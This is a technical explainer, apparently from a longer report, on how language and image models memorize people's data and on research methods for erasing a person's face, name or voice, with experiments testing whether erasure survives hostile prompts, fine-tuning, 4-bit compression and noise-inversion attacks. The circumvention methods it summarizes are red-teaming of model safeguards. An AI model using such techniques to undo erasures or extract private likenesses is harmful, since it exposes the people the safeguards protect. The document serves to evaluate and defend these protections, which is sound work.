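To test whether a language model has memorized a passage, researchers usually give the model the passage's first 50 tokens and check whether it produces the next 50. Most studies count only exact matches, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of the passages in their training data. The range is wide partly because the estimates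 come from different models, datasets and procedures.

Open-weight models allow a more sensitive test. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measures the probability that a model will continue a passage exactly, instead of checking a single attempt. A single attempt would usually miss a passage with a 1% chance of appearing, but someone who asked a few hundred times would probably get it. One of the paper's examples is a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, measured in several sizes of Meta's Llama 1.

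Outsiders can usually examine only a commercial chatbot's output, as GEMA did when it sued over song lyrics from ChatGPT. But output that matches a text isn't always evidence of memorization. In an example from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), ChatGPT exactly repeats a line from *Star Trek* and then a piece of original prose that wasn't in its training data. A model can copy either one from the prompt. The paper therefore recommends comparing training text with similar text the model wasn't trained on.

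The same precaution matters even more for facts about people, because many such facts are short and easy to guess. A work email address often consists of a person's name and their employer's domain, so a correct answer may show only that the model has learned the usual pattern. A fair test would also measure how often the model gives correct answers for people who don't appear in its training data.

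The 50-token test can also miss facts that a model has learned. If a hundred articles mention the actor's home town in different words, the model may be able to name the town even if it can't reproduce any of the articles. The estimates of 0.1% to 10% therefore don't measure the share of personal facts a model can output.

### A celebrity, the actor and a private person

Johnny Depp appears in about 90,000 pictures in the training data that Verma and colleagues examined for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5. A company would have to remove more than 99.5% of them to get below the celebrity threshold of 371 for version 1.5. A search that misses 1% of the photographs probably won't break the link to such a famous person's name. Celebrities are also at the greatest risk of near-copies because their pictures are widely reposted, and a language model can learn facts about them from many passages.

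The actor's 2,300 pictures are also well above every threshold in the table. The company would have to remove about 84% of them to get below 371, and the removal might still fail if the remaining pictures were clear solo portraits. But the actor has a better chance than Depp, because a careful search might find enough of the pictures.

The licensed portraits may be safer in the general model than in the adapter, which is specialized for them. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes how someone could download a fine-tuned model and its base model, then use both to try to recover the training photographs. If the company shared the adapter, people might try to recover the actor's portraits in a similar way.

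A private person with five photographs online is far below the thresholds, and the captions may not include their name. If someone enters the name, the model will probably generate an invented face or the face of a celebrity with the same name. Models are also less likely to memorize text about this person. If the training data contain five passages about them, the average rates imply between 0.005 and 0.5 memorized passages.

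However, a single unusual photograph can be enough for a model to produce a near-copy, as the three unique pictures from Imagen show. Nasr and colleagues note that LAION contained medical images of several patients that nobody had meant to publish. A private person may be harmed much more by one such copy than a celebrity would be by another red-carpet picture. The private person's five photographs are also more than enough to use as reference images, whatever the model learned in training.

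These conclusions about private people are partly extrapolation, because even the least famous people in the NAMESAKES study have Wikipedia articles, and Verma and colleagues studied celebrities and politicians.

### When a search finds nothing

If the company generates 500 pictures from the actor's name and finds no copy of a training photograph, the true rate of copying could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million pictures from the same prompt would include about 6,000 copies. The test also doesn't measure how often other prompts produce copies. Even the much larger search by Nasr and colleagues used captions from only about 0.2% of Stable Diffusion's training pictures.

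A different method can also find pictures that ordinary prompts rarely produce. Sharma and Martiniani repeatedly added noise to a picture and let Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it, without giving the model any text. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the picture kept changing, then settled on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 rounds and later on a room with a white couch. The researchers found nearly identical product pictures online. Somepalli and colleagues had already found both scenes with ordinary prompts, so the result confirms that the method works but doesn't show how many other pictures ordinary prompts miss. The method requires control over the generation process, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has.

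The timing of a test matters too. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that researchers couldn't extract some email addresses from a language model at the stage of training when it saw them, but could at a later stage. When they repeated the training in between with different text, they usually couldn't extract the addresses. A company could therefore test a model, find nothing, and then expose someone's address by training it further on unrelated text.

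Automatic similarity scores for faces can also be low when people would notice a likeness. Alper and colleagues asked people to rate how closely SDXL's pictures resembled 100 celebrities, then compared the ratings with the automatic scores. The correlation was 0.74 for White celebrities, 0.44 for Black celebrities and 0.36 for Asian celebrities, and it was lower for women than for men. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a likeness is absent for some people than for others. A regulator would need to consider this when deciding whether the likelihood of extraction is "insignificant".

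## Experiments that try to remove one person from a model

If the company finds that its image model draws the actor from the name alone, but it can't afford to train a new model without the actor's pictures, it could try concept erasure. This cheaper kind of unlearning stops an image model from producing a named thing, style or person. Its aim is narrower than in the theory of unlearning, and researchers seldom compare the altered model with one retrained without the person's photographs. They usually check whether the name still produces the face and whether the model can still draw everyone else.

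### Giving the name a different face

Two methods from 2023, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) and concept ablation, still serve as baselines in newer studies. Both use fine-tuning to change the noise that the model predicts when the text contains a particular name. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, give a general formula for this family of methods:

$$\min_{\theta'}\;\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,c_a)\|^2+\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c_p)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,c_p)\|^2$$

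Here $\theta$ is the original weights, $\theta'$ is the new ones, and $z_t$ is a noisy picture at step $t$. The text to erase is $c_e$, such as "a photo of" the actor. The anchor $c_a$ is the harmless text that replaces it, such as "a photo of a man", and $c_p$ is any text whose pictures should stay the same. The first term shrinks as the actor's name comes to produce the anchor's picture, and the second keeps other prompts working as before. Fine-tuning typically takes thousands of rounds to reduce the sum over many noisy pictures.

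Concept ablation uses a generic anchor of this kind. ESD instead pushes the prediction for the name away from the target and towards the model's prediction with no text, as Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026) explain in *PIU*.

Pham and colleagues point out that a user can ask for a person without using their name, for example by typing "the first Black U.S. president" to get Barack Obama. Their add-on, Diversified Unlearning, trains on the name in everyday contexts, so that the model replaces Henry Cavill when the prompt is "Henry Cavill waving" or "Henry Cavill smiling" as well as just "Henry Cavill". A language model suggests the contexts, and the researchers keep only the prompts that reliably produce the person. The training prompts for celebrities still contain the name, so the add-on covers descriptions without a name only indirectly.

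### Editing the link between text and picture

In Stable Diffusion, the cross-attention layers carry the meaning of the text into the picture. They contain matrices of weights that turn numbers representing words into numbers that guide the drawing. UCE (Unified Concept Editing), from 2024, changes only these matrices. For each matrix $W$, it finds the correction $\Delta$ that minimizes

$$\|(W+\Delta)C_1-WC_*\|^2+\|(W+\Delta)C_0-WC_0\|^2$$

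The columns of $C_1$ represent the names to erase, those of $C_*$ their anchors, and those of $C_0$ the text to preserve. The trade-off is the same as in fine-tuning, but the formula involves no pictures, so a computer can solve for the best correction directly in about two seconds.

MACE, also from 2024, is meant to erase many concepts at once. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining small LoRA corrections with masks showing where the target appears in a picture.

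In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that adding a correction to $W$ disturbs too much else. They changed the matrices of a model drawing a cat in three ways. Halving all the weights hardly affected the picture, rotating all the columns of a matrix together changed what the model drew, and rotating each column separately ruined the picture. They concluded that the columns' directions carry the meaning, while the angles between them support the model's general ability to draw. Their method, OCE, therefore replaces $W$ with $PW$, where $P^\top P=I$, which changes the columns' directions but preserves their lengths and the angles between them. A single example is weak evidence for a general rule, but the method also did well in larger tests.

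### How researchers score an erasure

Researchers most often measure the erasure of a person with a celebrity classifier, a program that names the famous person in a picture. They generate pictures from the erased names and from other celebrities' names, then count how often the classifier recognizes the celebrity in each group. They need both counts because a model that produced only static would score perfectly on the erased names.

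Some studies combine the two counts in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either result is bad. When Sun and colleagues erased ten celebrities with ESD, the classifier no longer recognized the target in 90.2% of the pictures, but it recognized the other celebrities in only 34.9% of theirs:

$$H=\frac{2}{1/0.902+1/0.349}\approx 0.50$$

A classifier can recognize only the people it was trained to identify, so it can't measure whether anyone else has been erased from a model. Face similarity, which compares identity embeddings, works for anyone whose photograph is available. But it requires a detectable face, and an altered model sometimes produces images without one.

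Other measures assess the whole picture. The CLIP score estimates how well a picture matches a text, so it also responds to clothing and background. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two sets of pictures statistically and rises as they become less similar. Researchers use it to check general image quality or to see how much the pictures of other people have changed. Pham and colleagues instead used an image-interpreting AI model to rate each picture's resemblance to the celebrity from 0 to 4, then converted the ratings to percentages.

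### From ten celebrities to a hundred

Sun and colleagues erased 10, 50 and then 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and used another 100 to check for damage. For each test they generated 500 pictures of the erased celebrities and 500 of the others. The table shows how often a celebrity classifier still recognized the right person.

| Method | 10 erased: targets recognized | 10 erased: others recognized | 100 erased: targets recognized | 100 erased: others recognized | Time to erase 100 |
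|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% | – |
| Concept ablation | 25.5% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 11.1% | 90 minutes |
| ESD | 9.8% | 34.9% | 18.8% | 24.2% | 30 minutes |
| UCE | 2.5% | 90.9% | 58.7% | 76.8% | 2.1 seconds |
| MACE | 1.9% | 96.7% | 8.0% | 91.6% | 30 minutes |
| OCE | 0.6% | 96.9% | 3.4% | 94.4% | 4.3 seconds |

Concept ablation had the lowest recognition rate for the 100 targets, but only because the model could hardly draw any celebrity after the erasure. UCE worked well for ten people but failed for a hundred. Sun and colleagues explain that each additional name adds a constraint on the same matrices, and the constraints start to conflict. OCE avoids some of this conflict by treating the erased names as a group instead of matching each one to its own anchor.

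OCE's impressive result for 100 people is an average. The classifier still recognized the target in about 17 of the 500 pictures, which included only five per person. If the actor were one of the hundred and the classifier recognized the actor in none of the five pictures, the name could still produce the face up to 45% of the time, at the 95% confidence level.

Pham and colleagues also erased ten celebrities at once, with longer and more varied prompts. They tested each method with and without their added contexts, on 2,000 pictures of the erased celebrities and 1,500 prompts for 15 others. With ESD, the contexts reduced the erased celebrities' resemblance score from 11.8% to 5.5% and raised the others' score from 31.7% to 46.2%. With UCE, the erased celebrities' score fell from 4.5% to 2.8%, but the others' also fell, from 31.4% to 24.4%, so the paper's claim that the contexts consistently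 improve both erasure and preservation is too strong. In a separate test on Henry Cavill, moderately detailed contexts worked best. Very detailed ones weakened the erasure, probably because the scenery and other people in the prompt diluted the signal from his name.

The older methods can do much more damage to newer kinds of model. Developers often compress an image model into a faster version that generates an image in 2 to 8 steps instead of 50 to 100. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to erase Angelina Jolie from one of these faster models, a descendant of Stable Diffusion called DreamShaper, in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. UCE, ESD and concept ablation all reduced recognition of her to zero, but recognition of other celebrities also fell, from 68% to 26% with UCE, 20% with the best of three versions of ESD, and 13%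 with concept ablation.

Their own method, CePU, pairs each picture of the target with an edited copy that keeps the layout but removes her. Fine-tuning makes the edited picture more likely and the original less likely, using a measure suited to models that generate pictures in a few steps. Fine-tuning took about 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the classifier still recognized other celebrities 55% of the time. But on an earlier version of DreamShaper, the classifier still recognized Jolie in 19% of the pictures after the erasure.

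UCE preserved most other celebrities when it erased ten people from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but lost more than half of them when it erased one person from DreamShaper. A company therefore can't rely on a score measured on someone else's model. It has to test every version it offers, including fast ones it made before the actor's request.

### Protecting look-alikes

Erasing one person from a model is most likely to harm others whom the model represents similarly. Shivam and colleagues built Counterfactual Feature Steering (CFS) to protect them. Each time someone uses the image model, CFS changes the internal numbers that represent the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

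CFS relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites these internal numbers as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. Some entries respond mainly to one person. The method then works in three steps:

1. Average the entries for prompts that name the target and for prompts that don't. The difference between the averages, limited to the most telling entries, gives a direction $\hat d$ that represents the target.
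2. At each position in a new prompt, measure how far the entries $z$ lean in that direction from their usual average $\mu$: $\alpha=\max((z-\mu)\cdot\hat d,\,0)$.
3. Subtract that amount, $z'=z-s\alpha\hat d$, where $s$ sets the strength between 0 and 1, and translate the change back into the model's own numbers.

If a prompt has nothing to do with the target, $\alpha$ is near zero and the picture hardly changes. A prompt that describes the target without naming them can still trigger the edit. With Elon Musk as the target, "CEO of Tesla" produced a signal 63% as strong as his name did, and Bill Gates's name produced little.

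Shivam and colleagues wrote 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities but erased only eight of the celebrities, including Obama, Joe Biden, Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo. For each target, they chose four related people to protect. They then compared faces generated before and after the edit, using the same prompts and starting noise. An unchanged face would have a similarity score of 1. The average was 0.16 for the targets and 0.76 for the related people. General image quality barely declined, with FID rising from 15.7 to 16.1.

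These similarity scores come from 38 pictures of targets and 56 of related people. The comparison left out the 20.8% of target pictures in which the software found no face, and all the "before" pictures were generated by Stable Diffusion rather than being photographs of the real people. When Shivam and colleagues varied the prompt without any erasure, the similarity among the model's pictures of the same celebrity ranged from about 0.15 to 0.66, depending on the celebrity. A drop to 0.16 is therefore convincing for someone the model draws consistently, but it would prove little for a less famous person like the actor, whom the model may draw differently each time.

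Messi and Ronaldo were a harder pair because their directions overlapped more than most, so erasing one could still affect the other.

CARE, another method that works at the time of use, protects other people by changing the direction it subtracts. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, argue that the direction for a celebrity mixes what is special about that person with what all faces share. They therefore record a few concepts to keep, usually six, as the rows of a matrix $B$, and replace the target's direction $t$ with

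$$d=\left(\tfrac{1}{M}B^\top B+\gamma I\right)^{-1}t$$

$M$ is the number of concepts to keep. The formula shrinks the parts of $t$ that these concepts share, and a smaller $\gamma$ protects them more strongly. Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee, Marilyn Monroe and Melania Trump, one at a time. For Lee, the CLIP score fell from 30.8 to 18.4. FID for pictures of Tom Cruise was 5.9 with CARE, compared with 13.1 for AdaVD, the method that CARE builds on, and 71.2 for MACE. A high FID means that Cruise's pictures changed, but he may still have been recognizable, since MACE kept over 90% of other celebrities recognizable in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

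Too much protection can prevent erasure. In a smaller test, $\gamma=0.2$ erased Lee, but $\gamma=0.1$ left his CLIP score almost unchanged, at about 30. Erasure also weakened when the list of concepts to keep was closely related to the target, because the formula protected part of what made the target recognizable. For the actor, a list that included a sibling or a frequent co-star might have this effect. Melania Trump was harder to separate from others than Lee was, and erasing her changed pictures of Anne Hathaway slightly more with CARE than with AdaVD.

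CFS and CARE are closer to blocking outputs than to removing a person from the weights. Shivam and colleagues intend CFS for companies that run the model themselves, and say it doesn't resist tampering by people who control the software. The actor's company could use CFS on its website. It would be easy to switch on for one person, since it needs only about 925 kilobytes of data per target.

### Erasing a face that the user supplies

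All of these methods start from text, so they don't help when someone uploads a photograph of the actor. Cancino Estrada and colleagues studied Arc2Face, a model that generates new pictures of a person from an identity embedding of 512 numbers, computed from a photograph. Deleting a name would have no effect because users don't enter one.

Their method, PIU, fine-tunes the model so that the target's embedding produces somebody else. It chooses an anchor person whose embedding is moderately different from the target's, with a similarity of about 0.2. If the anchor is too similar, the face hardly changes, and if it's too different, the pictures deteriorate. The new noise prediction for the target is

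$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(c_a)-\eta\,[\epsilon(c_f)-\epsilon(c_a)]$$

where $\epsilon(c_a)$ is the original model's prediction for the anchor and $\epsilon(c_f)$ its prediction for the target. If $\eta$ is zero, the model simply learns to draw the anchor. A larger $\eta$ also pushes it away from the target. This push matters a lot. With $\eta=0$ the pictures still had a similarity of 0.56 to the target, and with $\eta=1$ this fell to 0.34. A second term in the training formula keeps other people's faces as they were. Without it, the model began to draw everyone more like the anchor.

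In the main test, Cancino Estrada and colleagues chose 50 people from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and erased each one from a fresh copy of Arc2Face. PIU reduced average similarity to the erased person from 0.78 to 0.31, while similarity for other people fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. UCE, adapted to this model, reduced similarity to the erased person only to 0.59. WID, an earlier method, erased the person about as well as PIU but reduced similarity for other people to 0.44.

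PIU goes further than retraining without the actor's photographs because it adds a special response to the actor's face, and the company would need photographs of the actor to create that response. In these experiments, the anchor was the average embedding of another person in the dataset. A company that copied the procedure exactly would make the model replace the actor with someone who looks like a different real person, who may not have consented either. An invented face seems a better anchor.

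*SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) deals with removing many people at once. It uses a generator that turns a list of numbers into a three-dimensional face, and a program that finds the list for a given photograph. An earlier method, GUIDE, redirected every erased person to the same average face. As the number of removals grew, other people's faces drifted towards that average too. Anyone who sees the average face can also tell that the person has been erased.

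SUGAR learns a different substitute for each person that keeps some general features but not the person's identity. It then estimates which weights matter most for similar faces and penalizes changes to those weights. Nguyen and colleagues tested removals of 1 to 50 people in detail and report success with up to 200 people.

The damage to retained people still accumulates with more removals. On FFHQ, a collection of faces from the photo site Flickr, the similarity of retained people to their earlier selves fell from 0.57 after one removal to 0.36 after fifty with SUGAR, and from 0.33 to 0.01 with GUIDE. Erased people scored 0.24 with SUGAR after fifty removals, so the gap between them and retained people seems to have become fairly small.

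A test with human judges was more encouraging. For each of 20 erased and 20 retained people, sixty participants tried to pick the right person from five pictures. They identified the retained people 86% of the time with SUGAR and 1.9% of the time with GUIDE. With either method, 80% to 100% of participants failed to identify the erased people. Random guessing would fail 80% of the time, so the participants apparently couldn't recognize them.

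### Teaching a voice model not to copy one voice

Voice cloning presents the same problem as Arc2Face, because the system copies the voice in whatever recording the user supplies. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that removing the influence of someone's training data isn't enough, and that the developer has to train the system not to copy that person's voice when a user supplies a recording of it.

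They also don't want the system to respond with one fixed disguise. If it always raised the pitch of the actor's voice, a user could lower it again. Their solution uses the behavior of VoiceBox, the speech model they started from, when it receives text but no recording. It then reads the text in a voice that varies with the random starting noise. Their method, Teacher-Guided Unlearning, trains a copy of the model to do the same when it hears the erased speaker:

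$$\theta^-(x^f,y)\approx\theta(y)$$

Here $x^f$ is the speaker's recording, $y$ is the text, $\theta$ is the original model and $\theta^-$ is the altered one. Ordinary training continues for every other speaker so that the model still copies their voices. In a simpler version, Kim and colleagues spliced together recordings of two speakers as training targets, but this gave the model less context and risked unnatural speech.

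To score the result, the researchers compared the voice embedding of each output with that of a random voice from the original model. A score near 1 on this measure, called spk-ZRF, means the substitute voices are about as varied as random ones. Teacher-Guided Unlearning scored highest of the methods they compared, 2.95% above the unaltered model. They report that the method stopped the system from copying the erased speakers and preserved high quality for others. But spk-ZRF measures variety, so it can't show how often a listener would still recognize the actor.

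*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* presents TruS, an alternative that requires no training. TruS finds the internal signals that carry a speaker's identity and suppresses them during generation, while keeping the rhythm and emotion of the speech. The paper reports that this works for people who were never in the training data. An actor who never dealt with the company could therefore opt out too, but would have to give it a recording first. The system might also stop copying the voices of people who sound very much like the actor, an audio version of the look-alike problem.

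### What the experiments leave out

Almost all the people in the image experiments are celebrities. They are convenient targets because classifiers can recognize them and the unaltered model draws them well, so a successful erasure is easy to see. Nguyen and colleagues used faces from Flickr instead, but their generator doesn't work from names. None of these studies erased a moderately known person with a few thousand captioned pictures, like the actor. The link between the actor's name and likeness may be weaker and easier to break, but a failure would also be harder to detect.

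Private people raise a further problem because, unlike Scarlett Johansson, many of them share a name with other people. Erasing a common name might change the pictures of everyone else who has it, including a celebrity who wants to stay in the model. The researchers mostly checked for damage to pictures of other celebrities and to images from generic prompts, so they wouldn't have noticed harm to less famous people who share an erased name.

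The models are also old or small by current standards. Sun, Shivam and Upman, each with colleagues, ran their main tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, and Arc2Face builds on version 1.5. Sun and colleagues also show OCE erasing Elon Musk from the newer FLUX.1, though they had to edit different layers because that model has no separate cross-attention layers. None of these experiments erased a person from a video model, where a face has to stay erased from every angle and in every frame.

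Real requests would arrive one after another for years, but most experiments remove one person or a group that the researchers chose in advance. Nguyen and colleagues tried four rounds of removals, each starting from the model left by the previous round. SUGAR preserved other faces better than GUIDE, but four rounds are few for a company with millions of users. Cancino Estrada and colleagues leave repeated removals from the same model to future work.

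In most of the image studies, removal counts as successful if prompting the model with the person's name no longer produces their face. A company's model could pass every such test and still reproduce a memorized publicity photograph of an actor when someone types the title of one of their films.

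## Tests of whether the removal lasts

A company that erases the actor's name from its image model will probably check the result with a few simple prompts. Once the model is in use, people phrase their requests differently, engineers fine-tune it for the next release, and others compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Researchers have tested models under these conditions after unlearning, and some have searched for an erased person without using any text.

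### Rewording the request

Pham and colleagues ran their test on ten celebrities with prompts at eight levels of complexity, a reasonable imitation of what ordinary users type. Other researchers build hostile prompts solely to get around an erasure.

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared simple and adversarial prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after everyday things such as airplanes had been erased. The unaltered model produced the requested object in 96.1% of its pictures. After erasure with ESD, simple prompts still produced the object 26.5% of the time, and adversarial prompts 66.7%. With UCE, the rates were 18.5% and 36.9%. A third method, Receler, uses adversarial prompts during training, and its rate was about 15% with both kinds.

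The most direct evidence about people comes from *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether the removal of Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and the singer Adam Lambert lasted. It used models altered with ESD and with STEREO, a 2025 method meant to withstand hostile prompts. The study had 50 target pictures for each celebrity and counted an attempt to recover the person as successful if a classifier identified them correctly.

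Hostile prompts written without access to the model's weights succeeded against ESD at most 12% of the time, while prompts optimized with access to the weights succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. All five kinds of hostile prompt failed every time against STEREO. With 50 attempts per kind, the true success rate of any one kind could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level, but STEREO's erasure is much stronger than ESD's.

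### Fine-tuning on other material

A company might fine-tune its model to improve the lighting or add a new style, without intending to bring the actor back. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of update can undo an erasure. The researchers erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of seven methods, then fine-tuned the altered models on pictures of other, randomly chosen celebrities. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased people.

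| Method | Recognized after erasure | Recognized after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

EraseDiff had the best score before the fine-tuning, but afterwards more than two thirds of the pictures showed the erased people. A company that tested its model only on the day of the erasure would have missed this. Even a small update can partly undo an erasure. In a test with ten celebrities erased by MACE, 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures brought some of the likenesses back.

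UCE held up far better than the rest. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that this is because it maps the name directly to something general, such as "a person", and changes only the layers that connect text to pictures. But in Sun and colleagues' test, UCE failed to erase 100 celebrities even before any fine-tuning. Its success seems to depend heavily on its setup, so a company shouldn't assume that its own version will last.

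To explain the effect, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyzed a simplified model in which a single matrix predicts the noise. Let $C$ be the directions that the erasure removed, and $S$ the directions in which fine-tuning pushes the weights. After a perfect erasure, the push back into $C$ is at least

$$2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma(S,C)}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how much $S$ and $C$ overlap. Pictures of any celebrity teach the model about eyes, skin and camera angles, which the erased faces also have, so some overlap is likely. The paper concludes that any overlap makes some return inevitable. However, it defines $\gamma$ as the smallest overlap among the fine-tuning directions. If even one of them misses $C$ completely, $\gamma$ is zero and the formula guarantees nothing. The proof therefore covers fewer cases than the paper suggests, and it doesn't extend to real image models, which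 aren't linear.

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) proposes a defense that a company can add after erasing a concept from a model. The company first chooses a few concepts that look like the erased one and records which directions in each layer are most active when the model generates them. It then trains the model for another 100 steps, removing the part of each update that lies in those directions. The aim is apparently to make the erasure depend on parts of the model that later fine-tuning is less likely to change. The defense takes about six minutes to apply, compared with two hours for an earlier defense, Meta-Unlearning.

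They tested it on Van Gogh's style and on golf balls, using four erasure methods and ten stages of fine-tuning. The results were mixed:

- After one version of ESD erased Van Gogh's style, fine-tuning raised recognition of the style to 71.4% without the defense and 28.6% with it. The paper counts this as complete protection because its threshold for a revival is 30%.
- After the same version of ESD erased golf balls, they returned with only 50 fine-tuning pictures. The defense delayed their return from the first stage to the fourth. To achieve this, the company had to protect things that look like golf balls, such as pearls and eggs. Protecting other sports balls delayed it only to the second stage.
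- With another version of ESD, golf balls returned at the fourth stage with or without the defense.
- UCE had failed to erase golf balls in the first place, and the defense couldn't repair that.

The paper's claim that fine-tuning "cannot undo" the erasure is therefore too strong. The defense constrains the company's own last training steps, but not the fine-tuning that someone else does later. The experiments also did not include a person. To protect an erasure of the actor, the company would presumably have to choose people who look like the actor, and nobody knows yet whether erasing a face would work more like erasing Van Gogh's style or erasing a golf ball.

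### Compressing the model

Engineers often compress a model by rounding each weight to fewer digits, so that it needs less memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can restore knowledge a language model had apparently lost. They studied unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities. After unlearning, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, but this rose to 83% when they were compressed to 4 bits per weight. Compression to 8 bits changed little.

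In one experiment, researchers tried to make a model unlearn the Harry Potter novels. They gave it the start of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the book, with 100 as a perfect match. The score fell from 99.8 to 13.0 after unlearning, then rose to 75.6 after 4-bit compression. A comparison model that had never trained on the novels scored 14.3 before compression and 13.6 after it. Compression alone doesn't add text from the books, so the unlearned model most likely still contained it.

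The cause is simple arithmetic. Compression replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta$:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

$N$ is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight is 200, so the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 9, both values round to 0 at 4 bits, and the compressed model is the same as if the unlearning had never happened. At 8 bits they round to different values. Unlearning methods usually make small changes to protect the rest of the model, and *QUAIL* (2026) points out that rounding tends to cancel small changes. A change of 6 with a step of 25 has about a 76% chance of disappearing if the weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries.

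Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a benchmark covering 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia. The table shows how much information about these people the models could still output before and after 4-bit compression. Lower scores mean better unlearning.

| Method | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Hostile questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, uncompressed | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
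| Gradient ascent (training in reverse on text about the person) | 46.1 → 64.6 | 27.6 → 49.3 | 51.2 → 68.6 |
| Negative preference optimization (treating that text as a bad answer) | 46.2 → 48.9 | 36.1 → 42.7 | 31.8 → 44.0 |
| Refusal training (answering "I do not know") | 76.6 → 66.6 | 25.7 → 47.3 | 34.2 → 66.9 |

Refusal training looked successful on direct questions, but the model could still answer most fill-in-the-blank questions, so it had mainly learned not to answer when asked directly. Its fill-in-the-blank score fell after compression only because compression made the model worse in general.

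The obvious remedy is to change the weights more. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the parts of the model most relevant to the targeted text. With one method, the Harry Potter score after compression was 16.1 instead of 70.9. With another, the uncompressed model's score on a test of truthful answers fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

Newer methods seem to have reduced this trade-off. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls compression one of the easiest attacks on unlearning because it requires no clever prompts or further training. With the paper's method, the score for reproducing news articles rose to only 5.79 after 4-bit compression. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at either 8 or 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) gets better results than Zhang and colleagues did while changing only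 about 0.1% of the weights. A company can probably prevent this problem in language models by choosing its method carefully. These experiments don't show how often compression would bring an erased face back in an image model.

### Visual tests without text

Most erasure methods for image models weaken the link between a person's name and face. The model might still be able to draw the face if something other than text prompted it. Xiang and colleagues tested this with an existing picture of the person. Their program searches for random-looking noise that the altered model, given an empty prompt, will turn into that picture.

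They tried this on twelve erasure methods across four kinds of target: nudity, Van Gogh's style, objects and celebrities. Against STEREO, where every hostile prompt had failed, the visual test produced a recognizable Taylor Swift in 94% of attempts, Adam Lambert in 64% and Elon Musk in 46%. Against ESD, it succeeded in 94% to 98% of attempts. They didn't test celebrities on the other ten methods, but results for objects were similar. The visual test also worked on PixArt, a newer model built differently from Stable Diffusion. After ESD erased parachutes from PixArt, prompts produced none, but the visual test recovered them in 42 of 50 cases.

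Weng and colleagues got similar results for objects. They tested erasure methods that didn't include training against hostile prompts. With access to the weights, they made erased objects reappear in more than 90% of pictures by starting from noise derived from a picture of the object. Most methods also failed against learned embeddings, in which a program creates a new "word" from reference images.

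The proposed defense, IRECE, works while the model is generating an image. It finds the part of the unfinished image that contains the erased object, replaces it with fresh noise and lets the model continue. This reduced reproduction by up to 40%. But IRECE relies on the original model, from before the erasure, to find the object, so the company would have to keep a model that can still draw the actor.

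### What a recovered face proves

Xiang and colleagues conclude that erasure methods often hide visual knowledge instead of removing it. But their own control experiment shows that recovering a picture isn't enough to establish this. They ran the same kind of search on an untrained network with random weights, which couldn't have stored anyone's face. The earlier version of their method, called TINA, still recovered a recognizable picture of Taylor Swift in 88% of attempts.

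The face must have come from the search itself, in which the program adjusts the starting noise until it leads back to the target picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, that noise consists of 16,384 numbers at the standard picture size, enough to hold a great deal of information about a face. Arc2Face, the model in Cancino Estrada and colleagues' erasure experiments, needs only 512 numbers to specify a face.

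TINA+ adds a correction based on how diffusion normally works. As noise gradually replaces a picture, the sum of its squared values, which Xiang and colleagues call its energy, should change in a predictable way. The expected energy at step $t$ is

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

where $z_0$ is the picture in the model's compressed form and $D$ is the number of values in it. The program compares this with the energy of the noisy picture it has actually found, $z_t$:

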